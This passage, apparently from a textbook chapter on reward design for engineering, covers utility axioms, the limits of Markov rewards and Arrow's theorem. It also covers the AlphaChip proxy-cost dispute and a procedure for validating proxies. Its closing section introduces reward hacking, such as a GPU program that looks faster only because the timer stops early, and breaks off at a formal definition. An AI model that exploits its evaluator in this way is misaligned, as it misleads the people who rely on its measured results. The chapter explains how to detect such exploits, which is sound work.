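Suppose an engineer prefers a $10 bracket that holds to a $1,000 bracket that holds, and prefers either to a $10 bracket that collapses. Continuity requires some chance of collapse at which the engineer is indifferent between the $10 bracket and the safe $1,000 one. If the engineer would accept a risk of at most one in a million to save $990, the score has to count a collapse as a loss of $990 million. If the engineer would not accept any risk, however small, there is no break-even point, and no finite loss can represent the preference.

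Giving safety absolute priority over cost therefore violates the continuity axiom, though the other axioms can still hold. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to extend utility theory to several dimensions.

Giving one goal absolute priority over another can make it impossible to score designs with a single number, even without gambles. Suppose designs are ranked by safety, which varies on a continuous scale, and cost only breaks ties. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line, running from the score of its most expensive design to the score of its cheapest, and no two stretches could overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so the stretches cannot all fit.

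Rounding removes this obstacle. If engineers record the safety factor to the nearest 0.1 and every design costs less than $10,000, then 100,000 times the safety factor minus the cost in dollars always puts safety first. Each step of 0.1 is worth 10,000 points, which is more than any possible difference in cost. This formula works for designs with known results, but when results are uncertain, it again puts a finite price on safety.

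Few engineers would want to give safety absolute priority over cost if they worked out the consequences. The chance of collapse is continuous, so two designs would almost never tie on it, and cost would almost never affect the choice. For the same reason, cost would rarely decide between rockets ranked first by altitude.

### Limits and risk

A more common rule is to set a limit and minimise cost within it. Limits on averages break independence. Suppose at most 1% of a factory's brackets may fail, and three production processes are available:

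| Process | Cost per bracket | Failure rate | After an equal mix with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0.5% | $150, 0.25% |
| B | $50 | 2% | $125, 1% |
| C | $200 | 0% | $200, 0% |

When each is used alone, A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. If half the brackets come from C, both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with B is cheaper. Adding the same third option to both has reversed the preference, so no utility can represent it. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained RL problems can violate independence in this way. They add that such a limit can make the right choice depend on events that could have happened but didn't. When a particular order goes to B, for example, B is acceptable only because the order might have gone to C.

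Risk aversion is easier to express, as long as the score covers the whole outcome. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a certain return of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5. A designer who prefers the certain return could score each outcome by its square root, which gives 2.24 for the certain return and an average of 1.66 for the gamble.

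Skalse and Abate prove that step-by-step rewards cannot generally reproduce such a curve. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the reward must work for every possible sequence of steps, two rewards that rank all the sequences in the same order can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. The limit comes from a lack of memory, which an example from Bowling and colleagues illustrates. A program receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of exactly 1. If the score is the average minus more than twice the variance, choosing the opposite is better, but a policy must remember the first result to do it.

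Skalse and Abate also identify an exception that covers many design tasks. If the possible sequences branch like a tree and never rejoin, a step-by-step reward can reproduce any curve. A program that builds a part and keeps a record of every choice has this structure. Skalse and Abate consider the exception unsatisfactory for RL in general because using it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. This objection is weaker in design, where the engineer usually builds the environment and can compute the score at the end.

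### Two pumps and two circuits

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks can be expressed by a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current situation and action. Their simplest interesting example of a task that no such reward can express has two situations and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each situation.

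Backup equipment poses the same problem. Suppose a machine has a main pump and a backup pump, and each can run on circuit 1 or circuit 2. The two pumps must use different circuits, so that one electrical fault cannot stop both. A program connects the main pump first and then the backup, without a record of its first choice. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the rewards for putting the main pump on circuit 1 or 2, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the rewards for the backup, after any discount. Then

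$$(a_1 + b_2) + (a_2 + b_1) = (a_1 + b_1) + (a_2 + b_2).$$

The left side is the total score of the two acceptable designs, and the right side is the total score of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable designs score 10, the unacceptable ones also average 10, so at least one of them scores 10 or more. No choice of rewards can make both acceptable designs score higher than both unacceptable ones. For example, with a reward of 1 for putting the main pump on circuit 1 and 1 for putting the backup on circuit 2, one acceptable design scores 2 and the other scores 0, while both unacceptable designs score 1.

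Giving the program a record of its first choice solves the problem, because the reward for the second choice can then be 1 if the circuits differ and 0 otherwise. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) describes a solution that needs no memory and uses two separate rewards, each with a minimum total. In this example, each pump on circuit 2 could earn +1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and each pump on circuit 1 could earn 0 on both, with minimum totals of 1 and −1. Two pumps on circuit 1 earn (0, 0) and miss the first minimum. Two on circuit 2 earn (2, −2) and miss the second. One on each circuit earns (1, −1) and meets both.

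Miura proves that enough rewards and limits can always separate acceptable from unacceptable policies, as long as the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. The number of rewards need not exceed the number of unacceptable policies. This bound helps little in a design task with millions of bad designs, although one limit often excludes many of them.

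Inexpressible tasks turn up even among randomly generated ones. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the less often a suitable reward existed. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, which a designer still looking for a good design doesn't have.

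### Several criteria at once

Skalse and Abate prove that when a task has several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of all policies only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out strict priorities, maximising the worst criterion, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising one criterion subject to a minimum on another.

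This is consistent with the earlier finding that a nonlinear score can select a compromise. Skalse and Abate average each criterion over everything a policy does before combining the criteria, so a policy that makes some light brackets and some stiff ones looks balanced, as it did under the limit on average stiffness. Scoring each finished bracket and then averaging the scores avoids this problem, and it needs only an ordinary single reward.

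Whether a reward can express a task also depends on what counts as expressing it. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a Markov reward is enough for any policy that involves neither chance nor memory, as Skalse and Abate show. But training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

Some goals concern what could happen. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks, and their example is that a program should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. Repairability is a similar goal in engineering, since a technician should be able to replace a battery even if it never fails. An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one known environment, but no single reward expresses it in all environments. A design evaluator can avoid this problem by testing the possibility directly, for example by simulating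 the removal of the battery from each design.

A program can still learn a task that no single reward can express. Skalse and Abate point out that if a smooth formula combines the average scores on the criteria, the program can follow the gradient of that formula. Algorithms also exist for some modal tasks and for the strict priorities and constraints discussed earlier.

### Arrow's theorem and design teams

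Engineers had a similar dispute well before the reward hypothesis. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no general method can combine several people's rankings into a group ranking and meet five reasonable conditions. *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) restates the theorem for design criteria.

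| Condition | For a team | For criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Members may rank the designs in any order | Criteria may rank the designs in any order |
| Collective rationality | The team's ranking includes every design and has no cycles | The overall ranking includes every design and has no cycles |
| Weak Pareto principle | If everyone prefers A to B, so does the team | If A is better on every criterion, it ranks above B |
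| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Only the members' views of A and B affect the team's order of A and B | Only the results for A and B affect their order |
| Non-dictatorship | No member's ranking always decides | No criterion always decides |

Hazelrigg applied the theorem to engineering in 1996, in an argument that Broniatowski (2017) sets out in *Do design decisions depend on "dictators"?*. If three people rank three designs as A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever design the team chooses, a majority prefers another. Hazelrigg imagined someone with such circular preferences paying a penny each time to trade one fruit for another, and ending up with the original fruit and three cents less. He concluded that popular methods for combining customers' wishes are logically inconsistent, and that the project manager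 should state explicitly the utility used to judge the design.

Hazelrigg's claim that virtually all groups have cyclic preferences overstates the problem when few people choose among few designs. With three people and three designs, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6% if all are equally likely. Cycles become more common as the number of designs grows, but only if people rank designs without a common pattern. In Broniatowski's simulations, a small amount of shared understanding of how the designs relate made cycles much rarer, and with slightly more structure the probability of a cycle never exceeded 5%.

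Scott and Antonsson (1999) answered in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design. The theorem allows voters to rank options in any order, whereas for nearly every engineering quantity, less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. If every criterion's ranking has a single peak along one common scale, Arrow's impossibility result no longer applies.

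Franssen replied in 2005 that combining criteria has the same structure as combining votes, and that criteria don't necessarily share a common scale even if each has a simple direction, such as "more is better". Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, supports this with four designs, labelled a to d in order of increasing power.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
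| Weight | a | b | c | d |
| Power-to-weight ratio | c | b | d | a |
| Cost | d | a | b | c |

For each criterion, it is obvious whether higher or lower is better. Yet a beats b on weight and cost, b beats d on weight and power-to-weight ratio, and d beats a on power-to-weight ratio and cost. Comparing each pair by the number of criteria each design wins therefore produces a cycle, so Scott and Antonsson's argument about single peaks fails.

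Their conclusion can still be right, but for a different reason, which is that an engineer knows more than the order of the designs. Jacobs and colleagues give an example in which using only the order changes the winner. They score three concepts on yield, safety, controllability and revenue. On a scale from 1 to 5, concept A gets a total of 14 points and B gets 13. With ranks from 1 to 3 instead, B wins by 9 to 8. Concept A is four points better than B on safety and one point worse on each of the other three criteria, but ranking shrinks its safety lead to two points. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, defend a method that adds up ranks and doubt that the inconsistency does much harm in practice, but an engineer who already has the measurements has little reason to discard them.

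However, Jacobs and colleagues cite proofs that the impossibility persists even with exact quantities, unless those quantities are comparable. Someone has to decide, for example, how many dollars a kilogram is worth. One designer or client can make that comparison, so Arrow's theorem does not prevent a single decision-maker from combining several criteria. Hazelrigg's warning is more serious for several stakeholders, because they lack a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

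### Getting a defensible number

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the classic account of how to obtain such comparisons from a decision-maker. Their method derives a *multi-attribute utility* from the person's choices between gambles rather than from weights that merely look reasonable.

For a bracket, an analyst first sets the best and worst plausible values of weight and stiffness. The analyst then asks the engineer to choose between a guaranteed weight and a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst weights, and adjusts the guaranteed weight until the engineer has no preference. That weight has a utility of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for the worst weight to 1 for the best. More choices like this give the rest of the utility curve for weight, and the same procedure gives a curve for stiffness.

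The next questions compare the criteria. The engineer chooses between a bracket with the best weight and the worst stiffness, and a gamble that gives the best of both with probability p and the worst of both otherwise. The break-even value of p is the constant $k_1$, and a similar question about stiffness gives $k_2$. The combined utility is

$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\,u_1 u_2,$$

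provided that the engineer's attitude to gambles on each criterion doesn't depend on the level of the other. If the constants add up to 1, this is a weighted sum. If both are 0.2, good weight is worth little without good stiffness, and the compromise bracket that no weighted sum could select scores 0.256, against 0.2 for each of the extreme ones.

With six criteria and four intermediate points on each curve, the engineer has to make 24 break-even judgements for the curves and six for the constants. If each judgement takes five questions, the engineer has to answer 150 questions before checking whether the formula's assumptions hold. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented that people contradict themselves when they choose between gambles, so the analyst also has to revisit inconsistent answers. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that similarly builds step-by-step rewards from break-even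 gambles, but it assumes that the preferences already satisfy all five axioms.

Jacobs and colleagues doubt that all the criteria in a real project are comparable. A product must have a minimum strength whatever it costs, and some people refuse to trade safety or sustainability for anything else. An engineer can treat the minimum strength as a constraint and ask about trade-offs only among the designs that meet it. Refusing to trade at all violates continuity. Early in an unfamiliar project, the engineer may also be unable to predict how each design will perform, and asking about preferences won't provide that information.

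When several people have a stake in the design, elicitation can produce a utility for each of them. Skalse and Abate cite the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that if the individuals and the group all follow expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In 2009, Keeney proposed a method for calculating a group's utility from individual ones. Jacobs and colleagues note that this method assumes utilities can be compared between people, which Arrow excluded.

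Suppose a customer gives two pumps utilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the manufacturer gives them 0.3 and 0.6. The first pump has the higher weighted average if the customer's utility gets more than about 43% of the weight. Someone with authority over the project has to set that weight, because no test of the pumps can determine it.

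## Checking a fast proxy against the finished product: chip layout

Even a formula that everyone accepts is of little use if its inputs misrepresent the finished product. Chip layout is a good case to study because engineers have both a fast proxy and a slow measurement they trust, and a long public dispute has led researchers to compare the two.

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing units. A block may contain a few hundred *macros*, which are large ready-made components such as memories, and millions of *standard cells*, which are tiny logic gates. *Macro placement* means deciding where the macros go. Standard cells are small enough for software to treat as points, but macros take up a lot of room and must not overlap. Poor placement makes signals travel too far or requires more wires in a region than can fit there.

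To evaluate a placement properly, engineers run commercial software that places the standard cells, routes the wires and calculates power, timing and area. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that this can take up to 72 hours, and that RL needs tens of thousands of examples. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations would take one machine 82 years, so the researchers, most of them at Google, looked for a reward that takes milliseconds to compute.

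### How AlphaChip places macros

Google DeepMind named the method AlphaChip in 2024, in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid of at most 128 by 128 cells and places the macros one at a time, largest first. For each macro, the policy assigns a probability to every grid cell. The program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, then samples a position from the rest.

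Once all the macros are in place, a quick approximate method positions the standard cells, which the program has grouped into a few thousand clusters. This method treats connections as springs that pull components together, while overlapping components repel each other. The reward is zero until the layout is complete, and then it is

$$R = -(W + \lambda C + \gamma D),$$

where W is an estimate of wirelength, C of congestion and D of density. The sum in brackets is the *proxy cost*, and lower is better.

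To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each set of connected points and adds its width to its height. A connection that spans 4 grid cells across and 5 up counts as 9. The real wire may be longer because it has to go around obstacles. For congestion, the program estimates how much of the wiring capacity each grid cell uses and averages the most crowded 10% of cells. Density measures how tightly the components fill the grid.

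This formula leaves out power and timing. Mirhoseini and colleagues expected wirelength to stand in for both, since long wires use more energy and delay signals. They noted that a fast reward works only if it correlates positively with the true result.

Much of the dispute is about timing. A signal has to reach its destination before the clock's deadline, and its *slack* is the time left over, which is negative if the signal is late. *Worst negative slack* (WNS) is the lowest slack of any signal, and *total negative slack* (TNS) is the sum of the slacks of all the late signals. If three signals have slacks of +20, −30 and −50 picoseconds, the WNS is −50 and the TNS is −80.

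Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five blocks of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running AI models. They compared it with human engineers and with RePlAce, a leading academic placement program. AlphaChip had the best worst negative slack (WNS) on all five blocks. Its total negative slack (TNS) was better than the human engineers' on two blocks and worse on three. Its layout took up 16% less area than the human layout on one block and nearly the same area on the other four.

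### Correlation on 30 layouts

The most thorough outside test comes from the University of California, San Diego. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (first posted in 2023, revised in November 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used three open processor designs with 133, 220 and 324 macros. They implemented each design in three manufacturing technologies (45-nanometre and 7-nanometre research kits and a commercial 12-nanometre process), for nine cases in total.

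For each case, they collected layouts from AlphaChip, simulated annealing, RePlAce, human experts, and a commercial placer from Cadence, then put every layout through the same commercial software, through to finished wiring. They ran three versions of AlphaChip. The first trained from scratch, and the second started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024. The third started from a model that they had pre-trained themselves on variants of the Ariane chip. They ran it only on the Ariane designs, and its proxy costs were worse than those of the version that started from Google's model.

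To test the proxy itself, they took 30 layouts of Ariane, the smallest processor, in the 7-nanometre kit. AlphaChip had produced all of them after training from scratch, and all had a proxy cost below 1.0. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of layouts and checks whether the one with the better proxy also has the better final result:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

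A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means one ranking reverses the other. Thirty layouts make 435 pairs. The last column converts each correlation into the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the right order, assuming no ties.

| Result after routing | Rank correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
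| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 55% |
| Standard-cell area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.051 | 53% |

The layout with the better proxy score had better timing only slightly more than half the time. With 30 unrelated layouts, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.13, positive or negative, so the correlations for wirelength and power are probably real. The other three are indistinguishable from zero, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest correlation with slack.

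Restricting the sample to low proxy costs also tends to weaken a correlation. Height helps to predict success at basketball in the general population, but it predicts much less among professional players, who are nearly all tall. For an ordinary linear correlation r, shrinking the spread of the proxy to a fraction u of its original value, with everything else unchanged, gives

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

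A correlation of 0.8 over all layouts would fall to 0.32 among layouts with a quarter of the spread. So despite the weak correlations in the table, the proxy may still separate terrible layouts from decent ones, which is most of what a policy needs early in training.

Google's researchers raised this objection to an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues' *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which used a cut-off of 0.9. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) pointed out that this cut-off excluded most of the study's own results and that the study gave no reason for it. The update's cut-off of 1.0 is easier to defend. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip nine times on the same chip, every run finished between 0.934 and 0.965, so a trained policy has to choose between layouts below 1.0.

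However, those nine runs also cast doubt on the figure of 0.090. Ranking them by published proxy cost puts 31 of the 36 pairs in the right order for published slack, a rank correlation of 0.72. Ten runs of simulated annealing on the same chip give 0.29. All three samples are small, so the proxy's correlation with slack on this one chip could be anywhere from negligible to useful.

### BlackParrot: the best proxy and the worst slack

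Correlations within one program's output also don't show whether a proxy can be used to compare layouts from different programs. The 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, a processor with four cores and 220 macros, is an example.

| Layout from | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength | Power | WNS | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | −230 ps | −3,012.8 ns |
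| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | −230 ps | −1,486.5 ns |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | −144 ps | −356.2 ns |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 4,822 mW | −205 ps | −1,203.4 ns |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 4,485 mW | −191 ps | −868.0 ns |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | −97 ps | −321.9 ns |

Simulated annealing had the best proxy cost but the worst total negative slack (TNS), and the reverse was true of the human layout. Ranking by proxy cost gives the correct TNS order for only two of the 15 pairs of layouts in the table, a rank correlation of −0.73. The three layouts from methods that did not optimise this proxy beat the other three on all four final measures.

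The clock period was 1,300 picoseconds, and the latest signal missed it by 230 picoseconds with annealing and by 97 with the human layout. If the delays stayed the same, the period would have to increase to 1,530 picoseconds for the annealing layout and 1,397 for the human one, so the chip could run about 10% faster with the human layout.

The components of the proxy help to explain the reversal. The annealing and human layouts have the same estimated wirelength, 0.054, so the whole gap of 0.385 comes from density and congestion. With each weighted at 0.5 in these runs, density contributes 0.224 and congestion 0.162. But the software routed both layouts without breaking the manufacturing rules. Once a layout has enough room for its wires, more room may be worth very little, yet it still improves the proxy score. Mirhoseini and colleagues described congestion as a constraint when they judged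 finished layouts, but their reward trades it off against wirelength.

The wirelength estimate also failed to show that the annealing layout needed 12% more wire after routing. The estimate is fast because it groups millions of cells into clusters, but the grouping leaves out where individual wires have to go.

The congestion and density terms may still be useful. Among the 30 Ariane layouts, congestion had a higher correlation with total slack (0.149) than wirelength did (0.019). The reversal was also much smaller in BlackParrot's 7-nanometre version. Annealing again had a far lower proxy cost than the human layout (0.808 against 1.186), but its total slack was close to the human layout's (−424.8 against −356.6 nanoseconds). Both results are consistent with Goldie and colleagues' argument that the weights need adjusting for older technologies.

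### How to judge a claimed win

A new method can look good because it was compared with weak baselines. Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, and reported that annealing's layouts had 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion on average, even though annealing used more computing time. Cheng and colleagues built a stronger version of annealing by adding more kinds of moves and running 80 searches in parallel, stopping nine times to copy the best eight layouts to all the others. This version had the lowest proxy cost of any method in six of the nine cases. Both studies used simulated annealing, so a large part of AlphaChip's original lead probably came from how the baseline was implemented.

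The methods also differed greatly in how much computing they used. Cheng and colleagues counted one GPU as ten CPUs, following Google's convention. By that count, on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, pre-trained AlphaChip used 21,507 CPU-hours, annealing 896 and the commercial placer 2.64. At the cloud prices they quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100, excluding Google's pre-training, and the annealing run about $36. The commercial placer's layout was better on every final measure. Had AlphaChip's been better, a company designing an expensive chip might well have paid $2,100 for it.

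Random variation between runs can also determine which method looks better. In the nine AlphaChip runs on Ariane, the proxy cost varied by only about 1%, but total slack ranged from −59.9 to −355.0 nanoseconds. Three of those runs used the same random seed and ended at −164.1, −228.0 and −355.0. Some runs with identical settings failed to converge. Mirhoseini and colleagues had reported that their method was stable over eight runs, but they measured stability by the proxy, which would not reveal this kind of variation in slack.

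Annealing's total slack averaged −93.7 nanoseconds over ten runs, compared with −160.0 for AlphaChip trained from scratch. The gap is about twice its standard error, so annealing is probably better on this chip. But AlphaChip would win about 21% of comparisons between one random run of each method.

Some of the results do favour AlphaChip. In the 45-nanometre version of Ariane, AlphaChip with Google's pre-trained model had a total slack of −52.2 nanoseconds, close to the human experts' −46.8 and far better than annealing (−116.8) or the commercial placer (−196.5). In the 12-nanometre BlackParrot, it beat every other program on total slack, though not the human experts. Cheng and colleagues write that the pre-trained version had better total slack than annealing in six of the nine cases, although their individual results support at most five.

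That count is fragile in either form, because the main comparison uses one result per method. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, AlphaChip with Google's pre-trained model beat annealing, −105.0 to −141.1. But −141.1 was the worst of annealing's ten runs, and five of the ten were better than −105.0. The same caution applies to annealing's narrow wins.

It also matters when researchers measure the results. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported results after a rough plan of the wiring, while Cheng and colleagues measured after the software had routed and optimised everything. In those final results, annealing produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, and the commercial placer produced the shortest wires of all in eight. For the two larger processors, human experts did better overall than pre-trained AlphaChip in five of six cases, and the experts took less than 12 hours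 per design.

### Google's case

Goldie and colleagues replied to the 2023 study, mainly objecting that Cheng and colleagues had not run the method as published. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch on every chip, whereas Google first trains it on 20 other blocks. Goldie and colleagues compare this to testing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, without first letting it see a game of Go. In their own test on Ariane, a policy trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in 6.

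They also objected that the study used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. It stopped some training runs while they were still improving, and it tested on 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, although Google designs for 7 nanometres and below. They replied that a proxy can be useful even if its positive correlation with final results is weak, and that the developers of AutoDMP, another placement program, had found that similar proxies correlate with final results.

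Goldie and colleagues' strongest evidence of quality is a blind comparison from May 2020, on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final results, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also came first more often than the human experts did. This design does not rely on the proxy, and it guards against favouritism. However, Google has not published the layouts or measurements, and the researchers say the software licences prohibit public comparisons.

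Google has also used AlphaChip layouts in products. Goldie and colleagues list 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next-generation Trillium and 7 in Google's Axion processors. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips. Critics had suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its research paper. Goldie and colleagues reply that the TPU project is worth billions of dollars, and that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts even after AlphaChip was ahead on the metrics.

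Production use is good evidence that the layouts meet demanding requirements, but weaker evidence that RL was the reason, because it doesn't show what strong annealing or a current commercial tool would have achieved on the same blocks. The first production version also used simulated annealing to refine AlphaChip's layouts, which shortened the wires by a further 1.07% on average.

### What the updated study settles

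Cheng and colleagues designed the update to answer these objections, and they consider all of them resolved. Some gaps remain.

| Objection | Change in the update | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and their own pre-trained models for Ariane | Results on blocks similar to those 20, which Google has not released |
| Too little computing | 256 collecting processes; same batch size as Google | Little; still 8 GPUs, a set-up that Google researchers had recommended |
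| Training stopped early | Twice the suggested number of iterations, with repeat attempts after failures | Why identical runs sometimes fail |
| Outdated technology | Added a 7-nanometre research kit and Google's own 7-nanometre Ariane | Timing after routing in a commercial process below 10 nanometres |
| Rewritten code | Google's own program calculates the final proxy costs | The source code of that program |

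The objection about pre-training is now much weaker for these chips. Starting from Google's pre-trained model usually improved the proxy cost but didn't reverse the main comparisons. On Ariane, it also didn't make training much faster, which contradicts Google's result. On a version of Google's Ariane enlarged to 532 macros, the pre-trained model succeeded where training from scratch failed. Annealing still reached a slightly better proxy cost on that chip (0.693 against 0.707) and took 10 hours instead of 189.

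The objection about technology has a partial answer. Google's 7-nanometre file lacks the timing information needed for a complete layout run, so Cheng and colleagues could compare only proxy cost and estimated wirelength on it. The 7-nanometre research kit does allow complete runs but doesn't correspond to a commercial manufacturing process. They also used the same proxy weights throughout, following Google engineers' advice on density, so they did not test whether tuning them for each technology would help.

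Only Google can test AlphaChip on the TPU blocks it was built for. Madden, a critic of the method, told Communications of the ACM that Google could also run the public benchmarks. The critics have kept some data private too. In 2024, Goldie and colleagues complained that they had asked more than ten times for circuit files from Cheng and colleagues' 2023 study without receiving them. Cheng and colleagues have since published their data and scripts, but still report the 12-nanometre results only as ratios, to protect the manufacturer.

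The dispute has also involved accusations of misconduct. *Nature* investigated and in 2024 published an addendum without retracting the original paper. Igor Markov's meta-analysis, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), is sharply critical but contains no new experiments, and its publisher has attached an expression of concern about its disclosures. After the addendum, Markov still said that none of the major concerns had been addressed, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

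Google and AlphaChip's developers do not appear to have published a direct reply to the updated study in 2026. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence. *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a page from its investor Sequoia Capital, credits AlphaChip with work on four generations of TPUs, but its summary includes no new benchmark. For now, the public evidence favours annealing and commercial tools on open designs, while Google's internal evidence favours AlphaChip on TPU blocks, and both could be right.

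Other researchers are still looking for a better reward. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes the effect of placement on final power, performance and area as an open problem, and proposes learning a reward from expert layouts. In *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement*, Gao et al. (2026) refine a policy with feedback from later stages of the design process. They report total negative slack 32.5% better on average than the next best method. But a 2026 placement contest ranked its entries by average proxy cost, according to naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. On BlackParrot, that ranking would have put the method with the worst slack first.

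### A procedure for validating a proxy

An engineer can run the same checks on any fast reward, such as an estimate of wirelength or the design-tool estimates of power and area in OpenAI's circuit work.

1. List the results that matter in the finished product, and decide which are limits and which are worth improving without end. Choose the slowest, most trusted measurement that the budget allows. For a chip, that means results after routing.

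2. Before training, collect about 50 designs from several sources, including an untrained policy, an existing optimiser and, if possible, human designers. Score them with both the proxy and the slow measurement. Calculate a rank correlation for each final result separately, because a good correlation with wirelength can hide a poor one with timing. Calculate it within each source as well as across them, since the two can differ as much as they did on Ariane and BlackParrot.

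3. Estimate the noise in the slow measurement. Repeat the same run with different random seeds. If a tool always gives the same answer, make a trivial change to the design, such as lengthening the clock period by a picosecond. Two designs that differ by less than this noise are effectively tied, and no proxy can be expected to rank them.

4. During training, regularly send the current best designs and a few random ones through the slow measurement. If the proxy keeps improving while the final results stall or get worse, stop and find out which term is responsible. The remedy may be a new weight, a limit in place of a reward, or a missing quantity such as timing. A revised proxy leads the search to different designs, so the engineer has to validate it again. This check can also reveal designs that exploit a fault in the test, but on BlackParrot ordinary layouts were enough to mislead the proxy.

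5. At the end, recheck the proxy among the best designs found, because a correlation from step 2 may not hold there. With 30 finished designs, a rank correlation below about 0.25 could easily be chance. With 100, the threshold falls to about 0.13. Thirty layout runs of 72 hours take 90 machine-days, or three days on 30 machines.

6. If the correlation among the best designs is weak, use the proxy only to draw up a shortlist and let the slow measurement pick the winner. Run every competing method several times, with a comparable computing budget, and apply the same selection rule to each.

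*Running the Lighthouse Loop* (2026), a textbook chapter on AI-assisted hardware design, shows why an engineer has to check the proxy against a more accurate measure for each new task. In its invented example, a more accurate estimate overturns the proxy's winner, but in the accompanying exercise, an actual simulator does not. Both outcomes occur in the Ariane data. Among the nine AlphaChip runs, the layout with the best proxy cost also had the best total slack. Among the ten annealing runs, the layout with the best proxy cost had a total slack of −95.7 nanoseconds, about average, while the layout with the best slack, −37.3 nanoseconds, ranked sixth on the proxy.

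## Finding designs that score well by exploiting the test

On the BlackParrot chip, the layout with the best proxy cost had the worst total slack, even though the program calculated the cost correctly. A design can also score well because the evaluator measures it incorrectly. For example, a program for a graphics processor (GPU) may appear 18 times as fast as the original only because the timer stopped before the work was finished.

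An engineer can usually tell these problems apart by measuring the same quantity in a different way. If the program is no longer faster when timed with another clock, the original timing method is faulty. If it is still faster but the product is no better, speed is a poor proxy for quality, and more accurate timing won't help. A program that calculates with fewer digits is harder to classify, because it does run faster, and whether that counts as cheating depends on how much accuracy the task requires.

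### A definition of reward hacking

Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for both problems. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average score that a policy π earns from the proxy, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ the average score it would earn if the reward measured the real goal. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

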